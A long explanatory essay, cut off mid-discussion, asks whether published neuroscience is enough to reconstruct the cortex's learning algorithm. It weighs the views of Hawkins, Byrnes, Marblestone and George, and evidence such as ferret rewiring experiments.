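# Can the Cortex's Learning Algorithm Be Reconstructed from Published Neuroscience?

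## What would it mean to reconstruct the cortex's learning algorithm?

The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. People rely on it for seeing, planning, deliberate movement and language. Much of what an adult's cortex can do, such as understand French, depends on what it has learned. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for over a century by slicing and staining it, recording from it, and noting what people and animals can no longer do after losing part of it. The reconstruction claim, which some theorists hold, is that the results already published are enough to work out how the cortex learns, but nobody has yet put them together properly. How plausible this sounds depends a lot on what "work out how the cortex learns" means, because some readings require far more evidence than others.

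### The cortex in rough numbers

"Cortex" usually means the six-layered part, also called neocortex or isocortex, which makes up about nine tenths of the human cortex. The rest, including the hippocampus, is older and mostly has fewer layers. Spread flat, the neocortex is a sheet with circuits running up and down between its layers. *Columnar connectome* puts its thickness at roughly 2 mm.

*The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, with about 16 billion (19%) in the cortex. The cortical figure is uncertain because three separate studies found averages of 16.5, 21 and 10.2 billion, and individuals within each study differed by 100% or more.

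Around 70–80% of cortical neurons are excitatory, meaning that when they fire they make the cells they contact more likely to fire. Most of these are pyramidal neurons, which have a cone-shaped body, a long input branch (a dendrite) rising towards the surface of the brain, and a single output fibre (an axon) that may run to another layer, to a distant area or out of the cortex. The other 20–30% are inhibitory interneurons, which make their targets less likely to fire and have axons that mostly stay nearby. The contact between two neurons is called a synapse. Its strength, the size of the effect one cell has on the next, can change with experience, and most theories of cortical learning are about those changes.

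There are a great many synapses to change. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex contains at least 4 km of axon and about a billion synapses, according to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*. The MICrONS project, which used electron microscopy to map about the same volume of one mouse's visual cortex, reports more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. So these synapse counts are accurate to within perhaps a factor of two.

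Anatomists also divide the sheet into areas, each with its own connections and specialities. *A Comparison of two Maps of the Human Neocortex* describes the map that Glasser and colleagues drew from brain scans of 210 healthy young adults, which has 180 areas per hemisphere, 97 of them new. *A new 3D myeloarchitectonic map of the human neocortex* points out that two other groups, working from different kinds of data, also found about 180, though maps with the same number of areas can still place the borders differently.

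Researchers are much less sure whether the areas divide further into repeating units. In the 1950s the physiologist Vernon Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. He found that cells lying above one another responded to similar stimuli, and that the responses shifted abruptly about every 500 micrometres across the sheet. He named these vertical slices columns and later proposed them as the elementary unit of the entire cortex. If he was right, working out one column would reveal much of what a reconstruction needs to know about the others. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, argue that the concept has persistently failed to identify such a unit. Stained tissue has no visible boundaries where the responses shift, many areas do not respond in columns at all, and columns vary in their presence between species and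 even between individuals. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys that researchers examined lack the bands of cells favouring one eye or the other, which are a textbook example of columns. *The life of the cortical column* recounts a review of fifty years of research by Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams, who came to doubt that the column has any function. Some researchers would replace it with a "canonical microcircuit", a recurring pattern of wiring between layers and cell classes that has no fixed edges.

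### What a learning algorithm consists of

Take an artificial network about as small as one can be. Two numbers come in, *x*₁ and *x*₂. A single unit multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, which *Deep learning for computational biology* gives as the most popular choice for this step:

*y* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂)

With weights of 0.5 and 0.25 and inputs of 1 and 2, the output is 1. Suppose the right answer was 2, so the error is 1. A standard rule changes each weight by a small fraction (say a tenth) of the error times that weight's own input:

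change in *w*ᵢ = 0.1 × (target − *y*) × *x*ᵢ

The first weight rises to 0.6 and the second to 0.45, and the same inputs now give 1.5, halfway to the right answer. Repeating this over many examples makes the unit better at the task, if such a simple unit can do it.

The programmer had to choose the three parts of the learning algorithm before learning could start. The *architecture* is the two inputs, the one unit and the thresholded sum. The *learning rule* is the formula for changing the weights. The *training signal* is the quantity that learning reduces or increases, here the gap between output and target.

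A middle layer makes the problem harder. A weight feeding a middle unit affects the answer only through that unit's outgoing weight, so the correction to the feeding weight (when the middle unit is active) becomes 0.1 × error × outgoing weight × input. Working out which connections should change, and in which direction, is the problem of credit assignment. The standard solution, backpropagation, passes the error backwards layer by layer, multiplying it by the weights on the way. A computer can look up those weights, but it is not obvious that a synapse in the brain has access to the strength of another synapse further on. Much of the dispute about cortical learning rules concerns this problem.

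In the cortex, the architecture is which cells connect to which, and how strongly at the start. The learning rule is whatever makes a synapse strengthen or weaken. The training signal might be a failed prediction, a reward or something nobody has thought of, and there may well be more than one. In *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) hypothesise that the brain has many such signals, which they call cost functions, and that these differ between brain areas and change over development. If they are right, a reconstruction has to specify each cost function, and where and when it applies.

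### The algorithm and what it has learned

None of the three parts contains anything about the task itself. The same code ends up with different weights when trained on different examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, base their argument on this difference between the code and the trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, the network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every one, but nobody can say from them how the network tells a cat from a dog. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, do not readily get below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people cannot interpret the shrunken versions either.

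They explain that learned content comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary detail. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. No short formula generates such facts, and an adult knows them about roughly 30,000 categories of object. A reconstruction of the learning algorithm can leave all these facts out. I think the reconstruction claim is worth discussing only for this reason, because a plan that required reading the synapses of 16 billion neurons would be hopeless.

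Lillicrap and Kording themselves call the argument a conjecture from analogy, and even a short rule can be hard to find. Someone who saw only the finished weights of the small network above, not the code, could spend a long time trying to guess the one-line formula that produced them.

Algorithm and learned content are easier to separate in a computer than in an animal. A programmer knows when training starts, but in a developing brain, waves of spontaneous activity in the retina shape the visual cortex before the eyes open. Animals reared without sight still have cortical neurons that respond most strongly to edges at particular angles. One can keep the distinction by counting what genes and development install as part of the architecture and what arrives through activity as learned. The length of the algorithm then depends on how much development installs, which is an empirical question.

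### Which level the claim is about

The vision scientist David Marr, with Tomaso Poggio, separated three questions about any system that processes information. Jonas and Kording (2017) restate them in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*: what problem does the system solve, what procedure does it use, and what physical parts carry out that procedure? For addition, the problem is to find the sum of two numbers. One procedure adds digit by digit from the right, carrying when needed, and another counts up one step at a time. Either can run on an abacus or on transistors.

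The reconstruction claim is about the middle level, specifically the procedure by which the cortex changes itself. "The cortex learns to predict its input" is a top-level answer that doesn't explain how the cortex learns to do this. A list of the molecules at a synapse is a bottom-level answer. The training signal belongs to both the top and middle levels, because saying what learning reduces partly describes the problem. Most of the published evidence is about physical parts and their activity, so reconstructing the algorithm means inferring a procedure from the hardware.

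### What anatomy, physiology and lesions can show

Anatomy bears most directly on the architecture, meaning which kinds of cell exist, where they are and what they connect to. A single wiring diagram shows the connections at one moment, and several different learning rules could have produced them. Physiology, the study of living activity, gives more direct evidence about the rule. An experimenter can make two connected neurons fire in a chosen order and measure whether the synapse between them strengthens, or can record during training and look for activity that behaves like an error or a reward. Lesion studies test which parts of the brain are necessary. Damage can have different effects before and after training, which helps to separate the parts an animal needs for learning from those it needs to use what it already knows.

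Jonas and Kording tested how far such methods get on a system that is already understood. They treated a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, as if it were a brain, with three video games as its behaviours. They had the complete wiring of all 3,510 transistors, which was enough to simulate the chip perfectly, but the analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several "types" when physically there is only one. When they removed transistors one at a time, 1,560 of the removals stopped every game, 1,565 stopped none, and some stopped only one game. The transistors in the last group aren't specialised for particular games, since they carry out simple operations such as parts of an addition. Recordings were no more informative. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but the five shown in the paper have no direct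 role in setting it.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the same point about lesions with a parable. A neuropsychologist studies a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer and correctly concludes that the video card is necessary for video, but she still has no idea how a computer works.

The chip does not learn, so it provides little evidence about whether experiments on synapses can reveal a learning rule. Jonas and Kording also applied the methods without a theory of what a processor is. They grant that testing the right structure would be reasonably easy if someone could hypothesise it, and people who propose a synthesis plan to start from hypotheses.

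### Three strengths of the claim

The reconstruction claim comes in three strengths:

1. **Weak:** theory is the bottleneck, and data are not. More thought about existing results would now bring more progress than more measurement.
2. **Middle:** a synthesis made now would yield an outline of the algorithm, with gaps that engineers could fill by trial.
3. **Strong:** the published record fixes the algorithm uniquely. Only one procedure fits everything known, apart from differences that make no difference to what it learns.

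Jonas and Kording lend the weak claim some support, because they dispute the common belief that neuroscience is mainly short of data, and they had unlimited data on their chip. But they also describe the existing data on the brain as very limited and the set of possible models as unbelievably large, which suggests a shortage of both data and theory. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) offers a clearer example. Researchers can know every connection in an artificial network, the activity of every unit, the plasticity rule and the entire training history, yet what it would mean to understand the network remains an open question. This shows that data alone do not produce a theory. The example gives the weak claim only limited support, though, because the plasticity rule is already known in the artificial network, and for the cortex that rule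 is a large part of what is missing.

The middle claim depends on the size of the gaps. If a synthesis left ten independent yes-or-no choices open, engineers would face 1,024 candidate designs and could try them all. Forty such choices would leave about a trillion. Engineers can narrow the search, since a half-right design that learns a little can point towards a better one. But each trial adds evidence about whether a design works, which the neuroscience literature did not contain. The more trials engineers need, the less of the finished system comes from published neuroscience.

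The strong claim could fail because of underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits several incompatible theories. *Beyond the reducing valve* cites a large comparison in which models with quite different architectures and objectives predicted the brain's visual representations almost equally well. That is one kind of evidence from one part of the brain, and anatomy or lesions might distinguish between the models. Still, a single pair of incompatible algorithms that both fit the whole record would refute the strong claim, though not the other two. Even if the strong claim is true, the algorithm could be hard to reconstruct, just as a coded message can have only one possible reading and still never be deciphered.

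### What would count as success

A reconstruction succeeds if it leads to code that learns what the cortex learns and does so for the same reasons.

A model can fit recordings very well without meeting the first half. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* describes a deep network that the MICrONS researchers trained on the responses of an estimated 75,909 neurons in their mouse to predict how those neurons would respond to videos. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a related model that extends such predictions to kinds of stimulus outside its training. Both models are useful, but the first network learned by matching recorded neural activity, which is not how a mouse learns to see. It captures how a cortex behaves after it has learned.

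The second half rules out systems that reach a similar result by another route. A large language model would pass a test of fluency alone, but its fluency is no evidence that the cortex learns by the same procedure. Code would provide better evidence if it needed about as much experience as an animal does, made similar mistakes at similar stages, and failed in similar ways when someone removed the counterpart of a particular pathway. The code need not imitate individual electrical pulses or contain any particular person's memories.

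An exact simulation of the tissue might learn everything the cortex learns, and by the same mechanism, without its makers knowing which details mattered. Jonas and Kording's simulated chip similarly ran its games without making clear how a processor works. To count as a reconstruction, the code has to be simple enough that its makers can say what each part contributes to learning, and can check this by changing the part and predicting what the system will then fail to learn.

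## Who says the literature already holds enough, and what is their argument?

People who think the published record is nearly enough often start from a 1979 *Scientific American* article by Francis Crick, who had moved into brain research after working out the structure of DNA with James Watson. Crick wrote that neuroscience was "conspicuously lacking" a "broad framework of ideas" for interpreting its different kinds of result. According to the history website Brewminate, he also compared neuroscience to biochemistry and genetics before molecular biology, and told a colleague that the field was "crying out for someone to pull it all together".

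The discovery of DNA's structure is an encouraging precedent. Watson and Crick did few experiments on DNA and worked mostly by fitting a model to other people's results. One was Erwin Chargaff's finding that DNA contains about as much adenine as thymine, and about as much guanine as cytosine. In the double helix each adenine sits opposite a thymine and each guanine opposite a cytosine, so the amounts have to match. If the cortex is similar, the journals already contain facts like Chargaff's, which will look odd until someone finds the right model.

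But Crick asked for more data in the same article. Siegel and Callaway (2004), in *Francis Crick's Legacy for Neuroscience*, list three methods he wanted: a way to stain all the connections to a single neuron, a way to switch off every neuron of one type while leaving the others more or less alone, and a stain that would distinguish the cortical areas. By the mid-1980s he was pressing younger colleagues to develop such tools, and in 1999 he brought molecular biologists and neuroscientists together to get them to collaborate. In his work on DNA, he'd had a few simple facts and could use mutations to test how function followed structure, but in 1979 no neuroanatomist knew how many neurons fed into a given cell.

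Siegel and Callaway think the gaps in knowledge were too big for Crick's method to work. They are writing about consciousness, Crick's main interest, which may well be harder to explain than cortical learning. But his description of a hard biological problem, one with an "almost infinity of plausible answers", also fits the cortex well. He thought neuroscience was short of both theory and data, so he doesn't support even the weak form of the reconstruction claim.

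Someone repeating Crick's complaint now would have a better case, because researchers can silence one genetically defined type of neuron with light, follow a cell's connections through a block of electron microscope images, and divide the human cortex into areas using brain scans. None of these methods does everything Crick asked for, but each has filled in some of what he said was missing.

### Hawkins: "We don't need more data"

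Jeff Hawkins, the engineer behind the PalmPilot, read Crick's article soon after leaving university and decided he wanted to work on brains. Hawkins (2003), in *How brain science will change computing*, quoted Crick's line about the missing framework but left out his request for tools. He described a field with a great deal of data on anatomy, physiology and behaviour but very little theory. About 28,000 people had gone to that year's big neuroscience conference, and he doubted that more results from them would help. He stated the weak claim directly: "We don't need more data -- we need a good theory about it." He told the story of Crick's article again in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). According to notes on a later talk, Hawkins (2012), in *Computing Like the Brain*, still called the field rich in data and poor in theory, and proposed using anatomy and physiology to constrain theories.

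In 2003 he blamed the missing theory on the false intuition that behaviour defines intelligence. He thinks intelligence is defined by prediction, and that the neocortex stores sequences of patterns and uses them to anticipate what comes next. He compared the situation to astronomy before Copernicus, biology before Darwin and geology before Alfred Wegener, who proposed that continents move. Each field had plenty of unexplained data, and the answer was already available.

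The history supports him less than he suggests. A synthesis of old data gave each field a good start, but at least two of them then needed new data to complete the theory. Wegener argued for drifting continents in 1912, from matching coastlines and fossils, but most geologists accepted the idea only after surveys of the sea floor in the 1950s and 1960s. Copernicus put the Sun at the center, but Johannes Kepler needed Tycho Brahe's new measurements of Mars to get the shape of the orbits right. Darwin is the best of the three examples, though he had no workable account of inheritance.

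Something similar happened to Hawkins. His current theory, the thousand-brains theory, says that each cortical column learns its own models of whole objects and that columns vote on what they are sensing. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, he explains that a column can do this only if it tracks where its patch of skin or retina is relative to the object. He thinks it does so with cells like the grid cells found elsewhere in the brain, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group reported grid cells in 2005, two years after Hawkins told his audience that nobody needed more data. He would have had a hard time reaching his current theory from the literature of 2003, though he can fairly reply that he was talking about what the field needed most.

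He now goes well past the weak claim to the middle one, that an outline is available now and the details will come from building. He says his team has used decades of papers to develop specific proposals about what many of the cortex's cell layers do, and that supporting evidence is all over the literature once you know what to look for. He concedes that they have only parts of an answer for abstract subjects such as democracy or mathematics, and he is willing to adjust the algorithm for different sensors. He sounds very sure of the outline, but he doesn't argue that no other algorithm could fit the evidence, which the strong claim would require.

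### A framework that may already exist

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist, and Andy Clark, a philosopher, think that something like Crick's framework has arrived. In a 2010 review Friston argued that several large theories of the brain can be unified, because each describes the brain as reducing much the same quantity. He called this quantity free energy. Free energy is never lower than surprise, which for a given sensory input is

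surprise = −log₂(probability the brain's model gave to that input)

An input that the model gave a probability of 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, and one that it gave 1/1,024 carries 10 bits. Calculating surprise exactly usually means summing over every possible cause of the input, which is impractical. The brain can instead calculate free energy and reduce it by revising its current beliefs (perception), changing its synapses (learning), or moving so that the world comes to match its predictions (action).

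Clark made the philosophical case in 2013. He described the cortex as a hierarchy in which higher levels predict the activity of lower levels, and lower levels send back the prediction errors. He argued that this gives a single model of perception and action and helps explain attention.

This would be a big unification if it holds up, but mostly at Marr's top level, which describes what problem the system solves. A network trained by backpropagation to predict the next frame of a video keeps prediction error low, and so does one in which each layer adjusts itself using only its own errors. Specific predictive coding models do specify an architecture and a learning rule, so they need their own evidence. Friston and Clark therefore give some support to the idea that theory can organise existing results, but neither argument depends on whether those results are enough to identify one algorithm.

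### Byrnes and the overhang

Steven Byrnes is a physicist turned AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence that runs on the same main algorithms as the human brain. He holds his view tentatively. In 2020 he wrote of a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" that people already vaguely understand how the cortex produces human intelligence, and that this understanding would grow into working AGI in perhaps a few decades. In his later series on brain-like AGI, he would not rule out 5 years, 20 years or 100. In June 2025 he wrote that nobody knows how the cortex works, that dozens of theories about what each layer does all disagree, and that the simulations built on them are toys. This is consistent with his 2020 gut feeling only if "vaguely" meant a very loose understanding.

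He also made a prediction in June 2025 that comes close to the reconstruction claim. He expects that once people understand in broad outline how the brain figures things out, they will find a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers on how the brain works in excruciating detail, from which they can quickly take any tricks they still lack. An overhang here is a stock of results that nobody can use yet and that becomes useful all at once. This is part of his argument that AI could go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability very suddenly. He guesses that crossing that gap would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and the overhang is one reason he doesn't expect developers to get stuck on the way.

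In Byrnes's argument, the papers become useful only after someone has the outline, and he does not say that the papers will supply it. He expects progress to come from researchers who play with small models and publish their code. His argument therefore supports the second half of the middle claim, that the gaps could be filled, but leaves open whether anyone could get the outline today by synthesizing the papers.

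Dileep George, who founded the company Numenta with Hawkins and later co-founded the AI company Vicarious, has had experiences that fit the overhang idea. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Brain-Inspired AI*, he says that when a question comes up in AI, such as what the sideways connections in visual cortex do, he often finds that experimenters have already studied it systematically. One of his examples is how neurons respond to a textured triangle on a textured background. They find the triangle's edges first, then the surface fills in from the edges inwards, and experimenters can tell which layers of the cortex carry which part of the signal. He adds that experimenters haven't built detailed working models of this process.

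George's example, though, shows what visual cortex does once it has learned to see. The literature could cover that very well and still contain little about how synapses change during training, so the size of the overhang has to be measured separately for the two topics.

Byrnes's own view of the learning algorithm is hard to check, partly because he deliberately says relatively little about the details. He thinks they would make AI more powerful while doing little to make it safe, and he wishes everyone else would stop trying to work them out until safety research has caught up. That policy is reasonable given his view of the risk, but it leaves readers with no algorithm to test. The reason he gives for his confidence is indirect. For years he has assumed that the cortex is roughly uniform and learns from scratch, which rules out many explanations in advance, and he keeps finding explanations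 that satisfy him where he would have expected dead ends.

Hawkins describes much the same feeling about the thousand-brains theory. If two careful readers of the same literature can each feel that the facts fit their account, when the accounts differ this much in detail, the feeling can't be strong evidence.

### The argument in five premises

None of these people sets out the whole argument in one place, but one can assemble it from what they say:

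1. All parts of the cortex run more or less the same learning algorithm.
2. A short specification is enough to write that algorithm down.
3. People can say plainly what the algorithm does for the animal, and can write code that does the same thing without copying the cells.
4. Published results rule out nearly every wrong algorithm.
5. What's missing is someone to put the results together.

If all five are true, someone well-read and inventive enough could write down the algorithm without another experiment. Hawkins openly holds the first, fourth and fifth, and Byrnes argues for the first three.

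If the first premise is true, a result from a cat's visual cortex also constrains theories of human language areas; otherwise, each area needs its own synthesis. Hawkins and Byrnes both accept the premise, with allowances for local variation, though they seem to count different units. Hawkins describes about 150,000 columns, each with 50,000 to 100,000 neurons. Byrnes describes 100 million repeating units, which is closer to the number of "minicolumns", thin strings of roughly 100 cells that Hawkins regards as doing little on their own.

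The second premise is separate from the first, because a cortex with thousands of different algorithms could still have a short specification for each one but a very long one overall. Byrnes defends the idea of a short specification mainly by pointing out that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome.

Byrnes defends the third premise with the example of the stomatogastric ganglion, a tiny circuit that produces the stomach's rhythm in crabs and lobsters. Neuroscientists have struggled for decades to explain how its few dozen neurons do this, but an engineer who needs a rhythm can write one line of code and ignore the neurons. Byrnes argues that the same should hold throughout the cortex, because if a circuit does something useful, there must be a plain account of what it does and why it helps, and somebody can write a program from that account. He is much less sure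 about the brainstem and hypothalamus, which contain evolved instincts that may have no simple rationale. By the same reasoning, he expects the principles of human intelligence to be easier to work out than everything a 100-neuron worm's nervous system does for the worm, since we at least have a list of human abilities to explain.

The crab example is a good reason not to copy biology in more detail than necessary. It's a weaker reason to expect success with the cortex, because the engineer in the example already knows how to make a rhythm, and stating that function nearly gives the procedure. We can also describe fairly well what cortical learning achieves, such as a baby learning to speak after a few years of hearing people talk. But that description tells a programmer very little about the procedure, which is the whole difficulty in learning a language. The third premise makes it likely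 that we could understand the answer once somebody has it, but doesn't show that anyone can find it.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which nobody in this group defends in any detail. Hawkins mostly points to the amount of data. But a hundred papers on the same question may settle only that question and leave the other design choices open. Byrnes describes dozens of conflicting theories whose proponents all cite the same literature as support, which is what one would expect if many of those choices were still open.

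One would also expect this if each theorist had read only a small part of the literature. Somebody who read ten papers a day would need 27 years to get through 100,000, and by then there would be many more. Perhaps the known facts do rule out most current theories, and nobody has held enough of those facts in mind to notice. This seems to me the best argument for the fifth premise.

Hawkins has a different explanation for why no one has done the synthesis. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he was told that he couldn't study brain theory because nobody would fund it, and the AI laboratory at MIT had already told him that there was no need to study brains. That may explain a slow start, but not the years since 2002, when Hawkins set up his own institute to do this work.

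Byrnes answers that simple ideas can take a long time to find. The Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, has had a million-dollar prize on it for years, and its proof may still turn out to be elegant. Statisticians were confused about cause and effect for decades before Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. Byrnes admits that very profitable technologies are rarely available for years before anyone notices. So the long failure to find the algorithm is some evidence, though not strong, against the fifth premise.

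### Marblestone's case for new maps

Adam Marblestone, the most interesting opponent of this view, praises Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk as a "remarkable synthesis of the neuroscience literature". Marblestone had himself proposed, with Wayne and Kording, that the brain trains itself with many cost functions. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out producing nothing useful and learns during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed by evolution and supplies the rewards and other signals that guide what the learning subsystem learns.

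Marblestone thinks modern AI has substantially mastered architectures and learning rules. He thinks the training signal is poorly explored, and he expects the brain's remaining surprises to be there. He gives the example of feeling shame after making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire. In Byrnes's theory, that shame comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no concept of a scientist. Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, use activity in the learning subsystem to learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. This connects a concept such as "important scientist" to an old, innate reaction. There could be hundreds or thousands of these assessors.

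Testing a proposal like that requires finding the assessors and tracing what feeds into them. Marblestone says that without a more unified map of the brain this would be "something of a fishing expedition". He wants brain-mapping megaprojects and new research groups, and expects them to take more than a few years to produce results. He points to the fruit fly, whose brain wiring researchers have mapped completely. The fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to a different compartment of its learning centre. A theorist who assumed that dopamine was a single reward signal would have been badly wrong about the fly, and would have needed this kind of data to find out.

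Marblestone has a stake in this question because he co-founded Convergent Research, a non-profit that has launched a brain-mapping group, but his point doesn't depend on that. If many of the training signals come from outside the cortex, even a perfect reading of the literature on cortical anatomy would leave part of the algorithm unknown. Defenders of the middle claim could reply that engineers can choose their own training signals. That may well be enough to build a useful machine, but it would be harder to call the result a reconstruction of how the cortex learns.

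Many neuroscientists are even more pessimistic and expect understanding the brain to take centuries. Byrnes acknowledges that plenty of people with this view know far more neuroscience than he does, but he thinks their goal is to know every calculation the brain performs and how its cells carry it out. He agrees that this could take centuries, and says that a working algorithm requires far less. He is probably right about some of them, since we can learn how memories form without knowing what any one person remembers. But others may be pessimistic because they suspect that the learning rule itself depends on messy cellular details. Byrnes disagrees with them about how the brain works, and separating the two goals doesn't settle that.

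### What Astera is paying for

In February 2026 the Astera Institute, a research foundation, put money behind a version of the idea. *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) announced that George would run its AGI division, with over $1 billion in committed resources over the coming decade. George works alongside Doris Tsao, who leads a neuroscience division that is trying to decode how the brain constructs perception and intelligence. Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, describes the two research programmes as "in tight integration", where discoveries about the brain shape the engineering and engineering problems lead to new questions about the brain.

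McCaleb doesn't name any particular experiments in the announcement. But Tsao is an experimentalist, best known for recordings from the patches of monkey cortex that respond to faces, and the people running the programme expect neuroscience discoveries, so they presumably intend to make some themselves.

The arrangement fits what George has said for years. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that wiring data cannot by themselves explain how the brain works, and that somebody has to painstakingly put the findings together in a computational framework. That is similar to Hawkins's view, but George also describes a loop. He takes hints from published neuroscience and builds a model that has to perform the task itself, such as recognising objects. To get it working, he has to fill in pieces that the biology didn't supply. He then checks whether those pieces make sense in the biology, and uses the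 model to come up with new experiments. He thinks the literature is already good enough to start from, which is most of the middle claim, but he also expects to need results that aren't in it yet.

The budget is only weak evidence, because Astera may be hedging and has reasons to study perception whether or not the work helps AI. But George has spent much of his career trying to turn published neuroscience into working machines, and he would have little need of a laboratory next door if he thought the papers were sufficient. The programme could give some evidence that they are sufficient if his group makes its main advances from results published before 2026. However, the modellers and experimenters work so closely together that it may be difficult to tell afterwards which of them supplied what was missing.

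## Is there one cortical algorithm, or many?

In a 1978 essay, Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex performs the same kind of computation. The tissue looks much the same from place to place, so he reasoned that visual cortex is visual because it receives signals from the eyes, and motor cortex is motor because its output goes towards the muscles. Almost nobody takes this proposal completely literally. Hawkins says that Mountcastle knew about the variations between areas, and that the issue is how much the areas have in common.

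Byrnes allows areas of the cortex to differ in their settings (such as the thickness of each layer), training signals and long-range connections. In 2020 he guessed that someone with the exact algorithm for one part of the cortex would be "years but not decades" from superhuman AI.

The transformer, the network design behind current language models, can learn to produce text, images, music or robot commands, depending on its training. So it is at least possible that a single algorithm underlies the cortex's many abilities.

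Byrnes also argues from anatomy that the six-layered neocortex and the older, three-layered parts of the cortex run related algorithms. In the strips of cortex between them, the number and thickness of layers change gradually, and in his view two unrelated algorithms couldn't blend like this. No series of useful programs leads from one that sorts a list to one that solves logic puzzles. But a programmer can gradually shrink some of the blocks in an artificial network until they disappear, and the network can still learn at every stage.

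The gradation is suggestive, but it rules out less than Byrnes implies. A programmer can also blend two learning rules, taking 90% of each weight change from one rule and 10% from the other, then 80% and 20%, and so on. The network might well learn with every mixture, even if the two rules were quite different. Layers are also part of the architecture, so a smooth change in them is weak evidence about how synapses change.

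### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for a shared algorithm comes from ferrets. Signals from the eyes and ears pass through the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, on their way to the cortex. Ferrets are born so immature that fibres from the thalamus reach their developing cortex only about 14 days after birth (Desgent and Ptito, 2012, *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness*). Mriganka Sur and his colleagues operated on newborn ferrets, cutting the auditory thalamus off from its normal input and damaging one of the places where fibres from the eyes usually end. Some of those fibres grew into the auditory thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with signals from the eyes arriving through its ordinary connections.

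In *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992) found that neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were tuned to edges, like those in primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. However, they responded to larger patches of the visual field than neurons there do.

Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, then compared the layout of these neurons in four rewired ferrets and three normal ones. In visual cortex, neurons that prefer the same angle sit together, and groups that prefer different angles are arranged around points called pinwheels. The rewired auditory cortex had pinwheels too. Its neurons were as sharply tuned as those in normal visual cortex, but the map was cruder, with 1.1 pinwheels per square millimetre compared with 4.5. The long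 sideways connections within the cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot labelled about 12 patches of connected cells in both visual cortex and rewired auditory cortex, but only about 4 in normal auditory cortex. The surgeons had not touched the cortex, so the different input must have caused these changes.

*Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections* (Pallas, Littman and Moore, 1999) reports no change in the layers of the rewired auditory cortex. The review *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* notes that the auditory thalamus also kept its normal arrangement of cells. This is roughly what one would expect from Byrnes's version if development fixes the layers and the tuning to edges depends on input.

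Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tested whether the ferrets could use this cortex to see. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the design. The team rewired only one side of the brain. They trained each ferret to go one way when it saw a light with its normal side and the other way when it heard a sound. Then they showed it a light where only the rewired side could see it. A ferret that took this light for a sound would have gone to the sound side, but the ferrets went to the light side. Mind Hacks concludes that they experienced the light as visual, though their choice shows only that they grouped it with other lights.

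The team also tested which part of the brain the ferrets used to detect the light. Destroying the normal visual part of the thalamus on the rewired side made no significant difference. When the team destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets became very bad at detecting the light but could still detect sounds. Desgent and Ptito describe a similar result in hamsters. Rewired hamsters with no visual cortex learned visual tasks as well as normal animals did, until researchers removed their auditory cortex.

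Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but think people read too much into them. Detecting a light doesn't require neurons tuned to edges, so the behaviour doesn't show that the new tuning was useful. This slightly understates what the experiment found, because the rewired pathway could also distinguish fine stripes from coarse ones, though less sharply than normal vision can. But that doesn't require knowing the angle of the stripes, so the objection is still mostly right.

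Their other objection, that auditory and visual cortex were similar to begin with, matters more for the reconstruction claim. The experimenters themselves thought the simplest explanation was that primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get. Desgent and Ptito report that touch cortex also acquires visual responses after rewiring, but it too is a primary sensory area. Makin and Krakauer call it an open question whether the same would happen in prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which has a different structure. So a theorist can fairly safely use results from visual cortex to constrain a theory of auditory cortex, but applying them to the areas involved in planning requires an extra assumption that the ferret experiments did not test.

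### What happens to unused cortex

Blindness and deafness are less artificial tests. In people blind from birth, reading braille or listening to complex sounds can activate primary visual cortex. In one experiment, blind people made twice as many mistakes reading braille when researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity at the back of their brains. Their visual cortex seems to have learned to process touch.

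Magnetic pulses over visual cortex cause blind people to make errors reading braille, but Makin and Krakauer doubt that this shows visual cortex processing touch. The pulses did more harm over visual cortex than over the part of the cortex that normally handles touch from the reading hand, which would be strange if visual cortex were only helping with touch. A later study found that pulses in the same region disrupted blind people's processing of word meanings, so the braille errors may not have come from disrupted touch. The effects of such pulses also spread beyond their target.

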